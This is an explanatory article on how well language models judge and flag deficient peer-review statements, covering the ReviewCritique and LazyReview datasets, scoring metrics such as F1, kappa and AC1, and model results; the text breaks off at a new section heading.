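# Can language models judge peer-review statements and flag the deficient ones?

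## What it means for a model to judge a review statement

In peer review, researchers read a paper in their field and write down its strengths and faults before a journal or conference decides whether to accept it. Reviewers sometimes make mistakes, such as asking for an experiment that is already in the appendix, misreading a table, or calling the work unoriginal without naming any earlier paper that did the same thing. Since 2024, several groups have tested whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can find statements like these.

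### How peer review works and why reviews need checking

At a typical AI conference, the organisers send each submission to several reviewers. Each reviewer writes a summary, a list of strengths and weaknesses, some questions and usually a score. The authors then write a response, often called a rebuttal. A meta-reviewer, whom many conferences call an area chair, reads all of this and recommends accepting or rejecting the paper. *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of papers on natural language processing, describes the meta-reviewer's duty as making sure that the individual reviews are accurate and constructive, so a person already has the job of judging review statements.

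Conferences expect reviewers to make mistakes. For its 2027 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2026) gave authors a week to "address questions or factual mistakes in reviews", but only if their papers had survived a first round. If the first reviews are negative enough, AAAI rejects the paper before its authors can answer, so a false criticism at that stage stands unless somebody on the committee notices it.

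Deficient reviews have become harder to notice as conferences have grown. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI's 2026 conference received nearly 29,000 submissions, about double the year before, and that its programme committee had tripled to 28,000 people. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had 76,139 reviews in the same cycle, and its organisers concluded that human judgement alone could not consistently find the bad ones at that scale (ICLR, 2026). They ran two detectors of machine-written text over every review and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had marked as wholly generated. Such detectors check who wrote a review, but they cannot tell whether its criticisms are correct, since both people and machines can write correct or false ones.

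### Three tasks

"AI peer review" can mean at least three things, and a good result on one of them is weak evidence about the others.

The best-known task is reviewing a paper, where a model receives the paper and writes a review or gives a score. In Verma's own experiment, six OpenAI models, the newest of them GPT-5, reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. The models were far too lenient. Four accepted nearly everything and the other two accepted about two thirds, while the real conference had accepted less than a quarter. The experiment did not test whether the models could spot a false sentence in somebody else's review.

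A judge model receives a paper and a review statement, meaning one sentence, criticism or question from a review, and returns a verdict on the statement. Du and colleagues distinguish this task from reviewing and call it the work of a meta-reviewer. But in much of the literature surveyed in *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), generating a "meta-review" means summarising several reviews for the area chair, which a model can do well even when the criticisms it summarises are false.

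The remaining task is comparing whole reviews. At AAAI's 2026 conference, all 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly identified AI review alongside the human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) that the authors and committee members who answered a survey preferred the AI reviews on several dimensions, including technical accuracy. But the human-written reviews that Du and colleagues collected are about thirty sentences long, and a reader can reasonably prefer one such review to another even when both contain a plainly untrue sentence.

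### One invented review

Suppose a paper presents a new filter for spam text messages. The paper tests the filter on three collections of messages and claims that it matches an older filter's accuracy in half the running time. A reviewer writes the five statements below.

| Review statement | What is the matter with it | Can the paper's text settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| "The authors test on a single dataset." | False | Yes: there are three |
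| "There are no results for messages written in capitals." | True but trivial | The truth, yes; the triviality, only in part |
| "Similar filters already exist." | Unsupported | No: the answer lies in other papers |
| "The idea is not exciting enough for this conference." | A matter of taste | No |
| "The two filters ran on different computers, so the speed claim fails." | Nothing, if the paper confirms it | Largely |

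True but trivial statements are the awkward case. 机器之心's *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article on complaints about the latest ICLR reviews, quotes the researcher Jiaxin Pei, whose main grievance is that AI reviewers cannot separate a paper's limitations from its critical problems. Pei notes that a language model can list a hundred limitations of even the best papers ever written. Another researcher quoted there proposed asking whether fixing the problem would change the paper's central conclusion. By that test, the complaint about mismatched computers matters but the one about capital letters doesn't. Having the paper helps because it contains the conclusion, but someone still has to judge how much the missing result matters.

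Anyone can see from the review alone that the reviewer who made the unsupported statement names no earlier filter. Checking whether such a filter exists requires looking beyond the review, and the reviewer may well be right that one does. A judge model that marks the statement as unsupported has therefore not shown it to be false.

Questions also complicate judging, because they can presuppose something false without asserting it. A reviewer might ask, "Why did the authors not compare their filter with an older one?" when that comparison is the paper's main result. A judge that looks only for false assertions would miss this error.

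The chairs of ICLR's 2027 conference make a similar distinction about papers. They call correctness mostly objective, though it can take a huge amount of work to verify, and significance entirely subjective. TMLR, a machine learning journal, seems to have made the same distinction in July 2026, when it began giving every submission one AI review restricted to soundness. Review statements can also take a lot of work to verify. To confirm that a paper lacks something, a judge has to read all of it, including the appendices. The judge also has to read the right version, because authors often fix a fault after a reviewer points it out, and a fair criticism then looks like an error when checked against the revised paper.

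Studies of judge models differ in how much of this table they cover. Some look only for factual errors, meaning statements about the paper that the paper does not support, and these can usually be checked against the text. Others look for deficient statements, a wider class that Du and colleagues define to include unsupported, unconstructive and merely subjective statements. For the wider task, a judge model has to match experts' sense of what counts as fair criticism as well as their reading of the paper.

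### Scoring a judge model

Researchers score a judge model by comparing its verdicts with expert labels, which are human specialists' verdicts on the same statements. These scores are easy to misread because most review statements are sound.

In a hypothetical example, experts label 60 of 1,000 statements deficient, and a judge model flags 80 statements, 30 of which the experts also labeled deficient. The base rate is 6%, close to the 6.27% that Du and colleagues found in human-written reviews.

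| | Experts: deficient | Experts: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| Model passes it | 30 | 890 | 920 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the experts', here (30 + 890) / 1,000, or 92%. A judge that flags nothing scores higher, at 94%, because it agrees with the experts on all 940 sound statements, even though it misses every deficient one.

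Three other measures leave the 890 easy cases out:

- Precision = correct flags / all flags = 30 / 80 = 37.5%
- Recall = correct flags / all deficient statements = 30 / 60 = 50%
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 43%

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either of them is low. A judge that flags every statement has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the base rate of deficient statements, here 6%, which gives an F1 of about 11%. In a set where half the statements are deficient, flagging everything gives an F1 of 67%. An F1 of 60% would therefore be a strong result on the first set but worse than flagging everything on the second.

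Cohen's kappa (κ) and Gwet's AC1 take another route. Both start from the observed agreement pₐ, here 0.92, and correct it for the agreement pₑ that chance alone would produce:

(pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two measures differ only in how they estimate chance. For kappa, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* sets out,

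pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

where p₁ is the share of statements that the experts label deficient and p₂ the share that the model flags. This is how often two raters would agree if each flagged at random, at their own usual rate. Here it comes to 0.06 × 0.08 + 0.94 × 0.92 = 0.8696, because both raters call almost everything sound. Very little room remains above chance, and kappa is 0.39.

For AC1 the general formula, which appears in *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, reduces with two labels to

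pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average of the two shares, here 0.07. The reasoning is that raters agree by luck only on cases where they guess, and that if nearly all the verdicts fall under one label there was probably not much guessing. Chance agreement comes out at 0.13, and AC1 at 0.91.

The same table yields a kappa of 0.39 and an AC1 of 0.91. The gap arises because the "deficient" label is rare. If half the statements were deficient, half were flagged and agreement were still 92%, both measures would be 0.84. The gap also appears in real data. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study of psychiatric diagnosis, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 on one disorder. The study interprets both figures using a popular verbal scale, which rates the kappa as "moderate" agreement and the AC1 as "substantial". *Some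 common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against this because the scale is meant for kappa and the two values are not comparable.

For the purpose of finding deficient statements, AC1 has a worse problem than its scale, as the two lazy judges show.

| | Flags nothing | Flags everything | Invented judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 6% | 92% |
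| Precision | undefined | 6% | 37.5% |
| Recall | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| F1 | 0% | 11% | 43% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.94 | −0.87 | 0.91 |
| AUROC | 50% | 50% | 72% |

The judge that flags nothing has a higher AC1 than the judge that finds half the deficient statements. AC1 reasonably summarizes how often two raters agree, but a high value is not evidence that a model can find rare cases.

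The last row applies best to models that return a degree of suspicion, say from 0 to 100, in place of a yes or no. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen deficient statement gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one:

AUROC = (W + T/2) / (D × S)

D and S are the numbers of deficient and sound statements, so there are D × S pairs of one deficient and one sound statement, here 56,400. W is the number of pairs in which the deficient statement scores higher, and T is the number of ties. Guessing at random gives 50%. The invented judge reaches 72%, with many ties because it only flags or passes each statement.

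AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing datasets but a poor guide to what a meta-reviewer would experience. A judge that catches 80% of deficient statements and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones has an AUROC of 80% regardless of how many statements are deficient. If half of them are, 80% of its flags are right. Among the 1,000 statements above, it would flag 48 deficient ones and 188 sound ones, so only about 20% of its flags would be right.

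### Where the expert labels come from

All of these numbers depend on taking the expert label as the truth. Du and colleagues decided not to rely on authors' responses for labels, although these are easy to obtain and show where the people who know the paper best think the reviewers went wrong. Authors are sometimes wrong and may overstate their contribution. They also give way to deficient criticism because they want the paper accepted, and they leave many statements unanswered.

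Du and colleagues instead recruited 40 experienced researchers, who chose papers in their own areas and read the submission, all its reviews and the authors' response before labelling each sentence. Two annotators worked on each paper independently. Where they disagreed, a senior expert who had served as an area chair removed or rewrote the annotations they found unconvincing. The work was slow, with each annotator taking on one paper a week. Each sentence ends up with a single label, which doesn't show whether both annotators found the case obvious or the senior expert had to break a tie.

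The disagreement limits what a score can mean. Suppose a second team of equally good experts labels the same 1,000 statements and also finds 60 deficient, but only 40 of those are among the first team's 60. The two teams agree on 96% of the statements, but the second team's F1 against the first team's labels is only 67%. A model that scored 65% on this set would be doing about as well as a qualified human, and the missing 35 points would not measure its mistakes. A score of 80% would be harder to interpret. The model might be better than the second team at recognising deficient statements, or it might only be better at predicting the first team's habits.

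Simple oversights by the experts also distort a judge's measured precision, and a few are enough when deficient statements are rare. If the experts missed ten deficient statements out of the thousand, a flawless judge would flag 70, but its measured precision would be 86% because the researchers would count the ten that the experts missed as false alarms.

More annotators would help with oversights, such as a mistake about the number of datasets, which one expert can settle by pointing to the page. They would help less with the statement that the spam filter is not exciting enough, because two experts can read the paper equally carefully and still disagree about whether the reviewer was justified in saying so.

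## Labelling review sentences as reliable or deficient (ReviewCritique, 2024)

The expert labels described above come from ReviewCritique, a dataset that Du and colleagues built to test whether language models can do a meta-reviewer's job one sentence at a time. They published it in 2024 with scores for six judge models, the best of which reached an F1 of about 22%.

### The dataset

ReviewCritique starts from 100 natural language processing papers submitted between 2020 and 2023 to ICLR or NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. The conferences accepted half of them and rejected the rest. Du and colleagues split the papers' 380 human-written reviews into 11,376 sentences, and experts labelled 713 of these (6.27%) deficient.

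That comes to a little under two deficient sentences in a thirty-sentence review. Of the 380 reviews, 272 contain at least one deficient sentence and 108 contain none. Deficient sentences are more common in reviews of rejected papers (7.40% of sentences) than in reviews of accepted ones (5.26%). Du and colleagues suspect that reviewers who intend to reject a paper collect extra weaknesses to justify the decision.

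The papers and reviews come from OpenReview, a public website that keeps each paper's revision history. Du and colleagues took the last version of each paper from before the submission deadline, so the experts checked each review sentence against the text that the reviewer had read.

Of the 40 experts, 16 had a PhD and 15 had served as area chairs. Du and colleagues do not report how often the two annotators on a paper agreed before the senior expert intervened. Without that figure, it is hard to estimate what F1 a second team of experts would reach, so there is no human benchmark for the models' scores.

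A sentence counts as deficient if it does any one of these things:

- gets the paper wrong, through a factual error or a misinterpretation
- gives no constructive feedback
- passes an overly subjective, emotional or offensive judgement
- describes a downside of the paper without supporting evidence

The criterion about constructive feedback is hard to apply literally. "The paper presents a new spam filter" gives no constructive feedback, but no sensible area chair would call it deficient. The experts could rely on their sense of what a review is for. The models received the same four criteria, and a model that applied this one literally would flag many harmless sentences.

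The annotation team also sorted the deficient sentences into 23 error types. In 163 cases the reviewer had misunderstood the paper, in 140 the reviewer had overlooked something the paper states, and in 130 the objection showed a lack of knowledge of the field. Together these three types make up 61% of the deficient sentences. They are hard to tell apart, since a reviewer who overlooks a paragraph will often misunderstand the paper. *Defend* (Khatri and Patwardhan, 2026), a paper about a tool that helps authors write rebuttals, reused part of the data and merged these types because they were so similar.

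ReviewCritique also contains 60 reviews that GPT-4, Claude Opus and Gemini 1.5 wrote for 20 of the papers. Experts labelled 14% of the sentences deficient, more than twice the rate in human-written reviews, and the most common defect was a request for work outside the paper's scope. These results describe models only as reviewers, because Du and colleagues used only the human-written reviews to test models as judges.

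Du and colleagues distrusted authors' rebuttals as a source of labels because authors can be wrong or give in to bad criticism, and because rebuttals mostly answer the listed weaknesses, while a review can also go wrong in its summary or its praise. Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *PaperCritic*, also describe author responses as noisy labels of review quality. But Du and colleagues still gave the judge models the rebuttals to read. A model could therefore find some deficient sentences by noticing where the authors objected, which a tool that checked reviews before the authors replied could not do.

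### Two ways of asking

Du and colleagues wrote two prompts, Labeling-All and Select-Deficient, which differ only in the answer requested. Both give the model the role of meta-reviewer for a natural language processing conference and include the four criteria, the paper's title and text, one review with its sentences numbered, and the authors' rebuttal.

In Labeling-All, the model must judge every sentence. It writes the sentence's number, then "Yes" if the sentence is reliable, or "No" and a reason if it is deficient. This format is awkward because it follows an instruction to assess whether each sentence is deficient, where "Yes" would naturally mean deficient.

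In Select-Deficient, the model lists only the numbers of the deficient sentences, with a reason for each. Any sentence it leaves out counts as reliable, whether the model judged it sound or skipped it.

Here is how the two might work on a short review of the spam filter paper. The review, the expert labels and the model's answers are invented.

| No. | Sentence | Experts | Labeling-All answer | Select-Deficient answer |
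|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The paper presents a new filter for spam text messages." | Reliable | Yes | (not listed) |
| 2 | "It is very clearly written." | Deficient: the method section is confusing | Yes | (not listed) |
| 3 | "The authors test on a single dataset." | Deficient: there are three | No: there are three | Listed: there are three |
| 4 | "The two filters ran on different computers, so the speed claim fails." | Reliable | No: too harsh | (not listed) |
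| 5 | "Similar filters already exist." | Deficient: names none | Yes | Listed: names none |

Labeling-All flags sentences 3 and 4, so its precision is 50% and its recall is 33%. Select-Deficient flags sentences 3 and 5, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 67%.

Du and colleagues then combined the answers in two ways. Under Both "No", a sentence counts as deficient only if both prompts flag it. In the example, only sentence 3 meets this rule, so precision is 100% and recall is 33%. Under Either "No", one flag is enough, so sentences 3, 4 and 5 count, and precision and recall are both 67%. Neither rule catches sentence 2, because neither prompt flagged its praise.

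The judge models had less information than the experts. The experts had read every review of the paper and the area chair's meta-review, while each prompt contained one review and no meta-review. The models also saw no figures or tables. The two Llama models could process only about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so Du and colleagues truncated the paper's text for them. The removed text would have included some of the evidence against false criticisms.

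### How often the models were right

The table gives each model's F1 for each way of using the prompts, with precision and recall in brackets. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Labeling-All | Select-Deficient | Both "No" | Either "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18.38 (14.91, 34.49) | 20.30 (17.18, 34.59) | 16.85 (18.71, 21.40) | 20.66 (14.72, 47.68) |
| Claude Opus | 20.35 (16.86, 34.26) | 18.71 (17.69, 26.61) | 15.78 (17.14, 18.70) | **21.99** (16.94, 42.12) |
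| Gemini 1.5 | 19.76 (16.58, 34.13) | 19.72 (14.71, 43.60) | 18.28 (17.01, 27.05) | 20.34 (14.46, 50.37) |
| Llama3-8B | 12.22 (7.73, 45.95) | 14.88 (11.47, 30.29) | 12.46 (11.37, 21.27) | 13.35 (8.19, 53.61) |
| Llama3-70B | 18.19 (13.63, 42.49) | 17.46 (13.95, 31.16) | 16.67 (16.16, 23.51) | 18.43 (12.46, 50.02) |
| Qwen2-72B | 12.96 (9.97, 26.60) | 14.64 (11.35, 34.61) | 9.62 (9.07, 15.13) | 15.16 (10.49, 43.00) |

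"GPT-4" is GPT-4 Turbo, "Claude Opus" is Claude 3 Opus, and "Gemini 1.5" is Gemini 1.5 Flash, the lighter of Google's two main Gemini 1.5 models. The appendix lists a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint for "Qwen2-72B". Unless this is a typo, the bottom row describes a model about a tenth the size its name suggests.

The highest precision in the table is 18.71%, so more than four in five flags were wrong for every model and prompt. The flags were still better than random. Random flagging would have a precision equal to the base rate, 6.27%, and GPT-4's precision with Labeling-All is 2.4 times that.

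A judge that flagged every sentence would have an F1 of

2 × 0.0627 × 1 / (0.0627 + 1) = 11.8%

The best score in the table, 21.99%, is not quite double this figure. Llama3-8B with Labeling-All scores only just above the figure, and Qwen2-72B scores below it when both prompts have to agree.

This comparison is only approximate. Du and colleagues calculated F1 for each paper and then averaged over papers, so a paper with one deficient sentence counts as much as a paper with twenty. The 11.8% for flagging every sentence was instead calculated by pooling the sentences from all papers. Averaged by paper, it would probably be slightly lower, because the F1 of flagging everything rises less than proportionally with the share of deficient sentences. The models' lead over this baseline may therefore be a little larger than it looks.

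In a pool of 1,000 sentences, about 63 would be deficient. If GPT-4's average scores with Labeling-All applied to the whole pool, its recall of 34.49% would mean that it finds about 22 of the 63. Its precision of 14.91% would mean that it flags about 145 sentences in total.

| | Experts: deficient | Experts: reliable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 flags it | 22 | 123 | 145 |
| GPT-4 passes it | 41 | 814 | 855 |
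| Total | 63 | 937 | 1,000 |

In a thirty-sentence review, GPT-4 would flag four or five sentences as deficient, and on average fewer than one of those flags would be right. Accuracy in this table is about 84%, below the 94% a judge would get by flagging nothing, and Cohen's kappa is about 0.13. The pooled F1 would be 20.8%, compared with the 18.38% that Du and colleagues report, which gives some idea of how much the averaging matters.

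### The same model, asked twice

Du and colleagues combined the prompts to make their evaluation more robust, and they did not discuss how often the two agreed. But the recall figures contain the answer. Among the deficient sentences,

found by either = found by Labeling-All + found by Select-Deficient − found by both

For GPT-4 this is 34.49 + 34.59 − 21.40 = 47.68, which matches the table exactly. For Claude Opus and Gemini 1.5 the sum differs from the table by less than half a point. GPT-4 found 47.68% of the deficient sentences with at least one of the two prompts but only 21.40% with both, which is 45% of the deficient sentences it found.

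| Model | Found by either prompt | Found by both | Both as a share of either | Share expected if the prompts were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47.68% | 21.40% | 45% | 21% |
| Claude Opus | 42.12% | 18.70% | 44% | 18% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.37% | 27.05% | 54% | 24% |

The last column multiplies the two prompts' recalls to give the overlap expected by chance. The actual overlap is about twice that, so the models were responding to something in the sentences. This is still poor consistency for a judge, because both prompts supplied the same paper, review, rebuttal and criteria and differed only in the answer format. GPT-4 and Claude Opus each missed, under one prompt, most of the deficient sentences they caught under the other.

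It is unclear how much of this comes from the wording. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, and Du and colleagues report no repeated runs that would separate that variation from the effect of the format.

An area chair could not filter out all of a model's false alarms by trusting only the flags that both prompts produce, because the models repeat many of them. Converting precision and recall into counts, as above, gives a rough estimate of the overlap. Of the reliable sentences that GPT-4 wrongly flagged under either prompt, it flagged about a third under both. For Claude Opus and Gemini 1.5, the share is about 44%. Claude Opus repeated its false alarms about as often as its correct flags, so its precision hardly changed when both prompts had to agree (17.14%, compared with 16.86% and 17.69% for the single prompts). GPT-4's precision improved slightly more. Recall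 fell sharply for all three models, which is why their F1 scores are lowest under Both "No".

### Right verdicts and right reasons

Where a model correctly flagged a sentence, Du and colleagues compared its explanation with the expert's using two automatic measures, ROUGE and BERTScore. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest run of words that appear in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so a synonym gets partial credit. These are the scores, out of 100, for Select-Deficient.

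| Model | BERTScore | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.63 | 17.13 | 2.71 | 14.64 |
| Claude Opus | 57.28 | 20.18 | 3.69 | 17.52 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 56.46 | 18.47 | 2.98 | 16.38 |
| Llama3-8B | 55.23 | 16.49 | 2.22 | 13.65 |
| Llama3-70B | 57.09 | 15.94 | 1.95 | 13.78 |
| Qwen2-72B | 56.88 | 17.07 | 3.00 | 14.69 |

Du and colleagues conclude that the models can identify some deficient sentences but struggle to explain why they are deficient. The scores don't really support this, because neither measure tests whether a reason is true.

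Suppose the expert's reason for rejecting the review sentence "The authors test on a single dataset" is "The paper tests the filter on three collections of messages." One model writes "The paper tests the filter on two collections of messages." This is wrong, but it shares nine of the ten words and gets a ROUGE-1 score of 90. Another model writes "Results for all three corpora appear in Section 4." This is right, but it shares only the word "three" and scores about 11. BERTScore would count "corpora" and "collections" as similar, but it would also count "two" and "three" as similar.

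Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with a different kind of explanation in *AAAR-1.0*, a benchmark of four research tasks. They asked models to explain why a paper's authors had run a particular experiment, and compared the answers with experts' explanations. Llama 3.1-70B had a ROUGE-L of 29 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 19, but human annotators who read a sample of the explanations accepted 23% of Llama's and 61% of Claude's. Copying out the description of the experiment, which explains nothing, scored 22, more than Claude. Lou and colleagues found that the openly downloadable models often repeated or paraphrased the description they had received, which raised their overlap with the reference text.

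The low scores in ReviewCritique could therefore mean that the models' reasons were bad, or that they were good but worded differently from the experts'. Scoring one expert's explanation against another's for the same sentence would have shown how high a competent explanation normally scores. The ranking isn't stable either, since Gemini 1.5 overtakes Claude Opus on ROUGE-1 with Labeling-All.

### What the models missed

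Du and colleagues also counted how many deficient sentences of each type GPT-4, Claude Opus and Gemini 1.5 identified. A sentence presumably counted as identified if at least one prompt flagged it, because they compare these counts with the recall under Either "No". The table shows the six types they describe as especially hard, followed by the five most common of the others.

| Error type | Deficient sentences | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Gemini 1.5 |
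|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate summary | 41 | 17% | 5% | 10% |
| Writing | 20 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Superficial review | 19 | 11% | 11% | 16% |
| Experiment | 13 | 15% | 23% | 23% |
| Contradiction | 5 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Unstated statement | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Misunderstanding | 163 | 47% | 68% | 74% |
| Neglect | 140 | 54% | 71% | 87% |
| Inexpert statement | 130 | 52% | 62% | 77% |
| Vague critique | 66 | 59% | 79% | 86% |
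| Out-of-scope | 31 | 45% | 68% | 81% |

The six hard types total 100 sentences, of which GPT-4 found 14%, Claude Opus found 10% and Gemini 1.5 found 15%. Of the remaining 613 sentences, GPT-4 found 53%, Claude Opus found 69% and Gemini 1.5 found 80%.

Most of the hard cases are not criticisms. "Writing" covers praise for writing that the expert thought needed to be clearer, and "Experiment" covers praise for experiments when the expert wanted more of them. Inaccurate summaries misstate the paper but don't criticize it. A "superficial review" sentence makes a generic remark about the presence or absence of weaknesses.

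Du and colleagues connect these misses with how the same models write reviews. The models consistently praised the writing of the papers they reviewed, even when the human reviewers and the meta-reviewer agreed that a paper was hard to follow. A model that praises the writing of every paper will not flag a reviewer's undeserved praise.

The prompts may also partly explain the misses. Their criteria mention unsupported criticism but not undeserved praise, so a model that followed them closely could reasonably label "It is very clearly written" as reliable. Whether a paper is clear enough is also partly a matter of taste, so some of these misses may be reasonable disagreements with the expert. The models were much better at catching the misreadings and oversights that can most harm a paper's authors, but this higher recall came with a great many false alarms.

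Added up over all types, the counts give a recall of 47% for GPT-4, 61% for Claude Opus and 71% for Gemini 1.5, whereas the averages over papers in the main results were 48%, 42% and 50%. A gap could arise if a model did worse on papers with few deficient sentences, since each paper counts equally in the average. But it is odd that the gap is around 20 points for Claude Opus and Gemini 1.5 and almost nothing for GPT-4, and Du and colleagues do not explain it. The reported recall figures for Claude Opus and Gemini 1.5, and the overlaps calculated from them, therefore deserve less trust than their two decimal places suggest.

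### Newer models

All of these scores are for models from the first half of 2024, which are now several generations old. AAAR-1.0, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, includes ReviewCritique as one of its four tasks. Lou and colleagues tested newer systems such as OpenAI's o1-preview on the other three tasks but reprinted the 2024 tables for ReviewCritique, so citing the two papers as separate evidence would count the same experiment twice.

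Khatri and Patwardhan tried a later model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and report an F1 of 53%. But they used only four of the papers, regrouped the sentences into 185 longer segments and relabelled these themselves. A segment of several sentences is more likely to contain something deficient, so flagging every segment would probably score higher too. Their labelling also gives a rough idea of the missing human ceiling. One researcher labelled the segments and another checked the labels, and they agreed on 86% of them before discussion. That figure is probably too high, since the checker could see the first answer.

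Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and other recent models on the same reviews in *PremiseCheck*, but they relabelled the reviews for factual errors alone. None of these studies tests a newer model on the original labels. Such a test would be easy to run, but the reviews have been public for years and the labels since 2024, so a good score might partly reflect what the model had seen in training.

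Some evidence from other data suggests that judge models have improved a lot. Ryu and colleagues had three experts rate 226 criticisms of seven ICLR submissions for soundness (whether the criticism rests on correct premises). They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two raters rank the items the same way and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The experts' ratings correlated with one another at 0.64 on average, and GPT-5.4's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.65.

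On that task GPT-5.4 agreed with an expert about as well as another expert would. The task is probably easier than ReviewCritique in one respect, because faulty criticisms were more common. The sample came from a collection of 23,000 human-written and generated criticisms, of which GPT-5.4 rated 45% as not sound, whereas only six in a hundred ReviewCritique sentences were deficient. Ryu and colleagues had also removed everything that did not assess the paper's soundness, which would exclude most of the summaries and praise that the 2024 models failed to flag.

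## Naming the kind of defect (LazyReview, ReviewGuard and TADDLE)

ReviewCritique sorts deficient sentences into 23 error types, but the judge models only had to flag a sentence and explain why. A reviewer told only that a sentence is deficient may not know how to fix it. A comment such as "This asks for an extra experiment without a reason" is easier to act on, because the reviewer can add the reason or move the request to the optional suggestions.

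Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LAZYREVIEW*, had four PhD students rewrite 50 reviews. One pair used only the reviewing guidelines, while the other also had labels naming the defects. Two researchers compared the rewrites and judged the second pair's more constructive in 70% of comparisons and less constructive in 25%. Some of the gap may reflect differences in writing skill, since only two people wrote under each condition. Neither pair received a plain "deficient" flag, so the experiment can't separate the value of naming a defect from the value of pointing it out.

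### Names for lazy criticism

LazyReview takes most of its defect names from ACL Rolling Review, which runs the reviewing for the main natural language processing conferences. Its guidelines list 14 shortcuts, called "lazy thinking", that reviewers use to dismiss papers. These are some of them, with examples from real reviews.

| Class | Example | The guidelines' objection |
|---|---|---|
| Extra experiment | "I suggest conducting experiments on more datasets" | One can always think of another; fair only if the existing ones don't support the paper's claim |
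| Not novel | "still useful but not very novel" | Needs references |
| Contradicts expectations | "this contradicts my prior assumption" | Possible confirmation bias |
| Not tested on English | "The evaluation is done on German data only" | English-only work has the same limitation |
| Language errors | "would be easy to follow with English proofreading" | Content matters more if the text is clear enough |

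GPT-4 picked 1,776 candidate segments, each one to five sentences long, from the weaknesses sections of 684 reviews. Two PhD students labelled 500 of them using 16 classes of laziness, plus "none" and "not enough information", and a senior researcher settled disagreements. In a check of 100 candidates, 74% were lazy. Purkayastha and colleagues also report a recall of 100%, but the sample contained only segments that GPT-4 had picked, so the check could not find any it had missed. The high share of lazy segments makes the dataset an easier test than a whole review.

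The students read the full review but not the paper. This matters little for "not novel", since the review alone shows whether the claim has references. But a request for an extra experiment is fair if the paper's experiments are insufficient, which is hard to know without reading the paper. Extra-experiment requests are also the most common class in the dataset.

With the original guidelines, the two students' Cohen's kappa was only 0.31. Longer definitions raised it to 0.38, and adding examples raised it to 0.52 on a new set of segments. A second team went through the same rounds and reached 0.48.

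Some segments also don't fit a single defect label. One example of the class "not surprising" begins with the observation that results with and without a technique overlap, which could be a serious, checkable criticism. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Purkayastha, Wan and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows a segment to have several defects.

### Prompts and training

Purkayastha and colleagues tested seven open models from 2023 and 2024 with 6 to 13 billion parameters, small enough for a conference to run privately. They asked each model whether a segment was lazy and, separately, which class it belonged to. The table gives the accuracy of one of the models, Qwen 7B, in percent. The first figure in each cell is for a prompt with only the segment, and the second is for a prompt that also included the full review.

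| Prompt | Lazy or not | Which class |
|---|---|---|
| Short definitions | 68.9 / 53.3 | 21.1 / 12.2 |
| Longer definitions | 70.4 / 56.5 | 22.7 / 13.3 |
| Longer definitions, new segments | 82.7 / 60.2 | 28.9 / 26.7 |
| The same, with one worked example | 86.7 / 62.2 | 31.1 / 27.8 |
| New segments, after training | 88.4 / 86.3 | 59.4 / 47.8 |

Each row is based on 50 segments, so the gains from longer definitions and from the worked example are about one or two segments each. On the yes-or-no question, the example helped some other models much more, such as Gemma 7B, which rose from 55.6% to 75.6%. Purkayastha and colleagues suspect that models learn the answer format from such examples more than the task. Adding the full review usually lowered accuracy, although the human annotators also saw the full review.

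For these accuracies, an answer is correct only if it names the class in nearly the expected words. When GPT-3.5 scored the answers more leniently, Qwen reached 56.4% on classes when given the worked example, but GPT-3.5 also accepted some wrong answers.

Training had the largest effect on naming the class. Purkayastha and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 350 of the labelled segments, mixed with general instruction-following data. A separate cross-validation, which rotated the segments used for testing, gave weaker results than the table. In that test, training raised Qwen from 53.4% to 69.3% on the yes-or-no question and from 21.1% to 45.5% on the class.

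The trained Qwen then labelled the remaining 1,276 segments. One of the original annotators reviewed 100 of these labels and agreed with them at a kappa of 0.56, about as well as the two students had agreed with each other. But the model had learned from that annotator's labels, so an outside expert might agree with it less.

### Training on a model's labels

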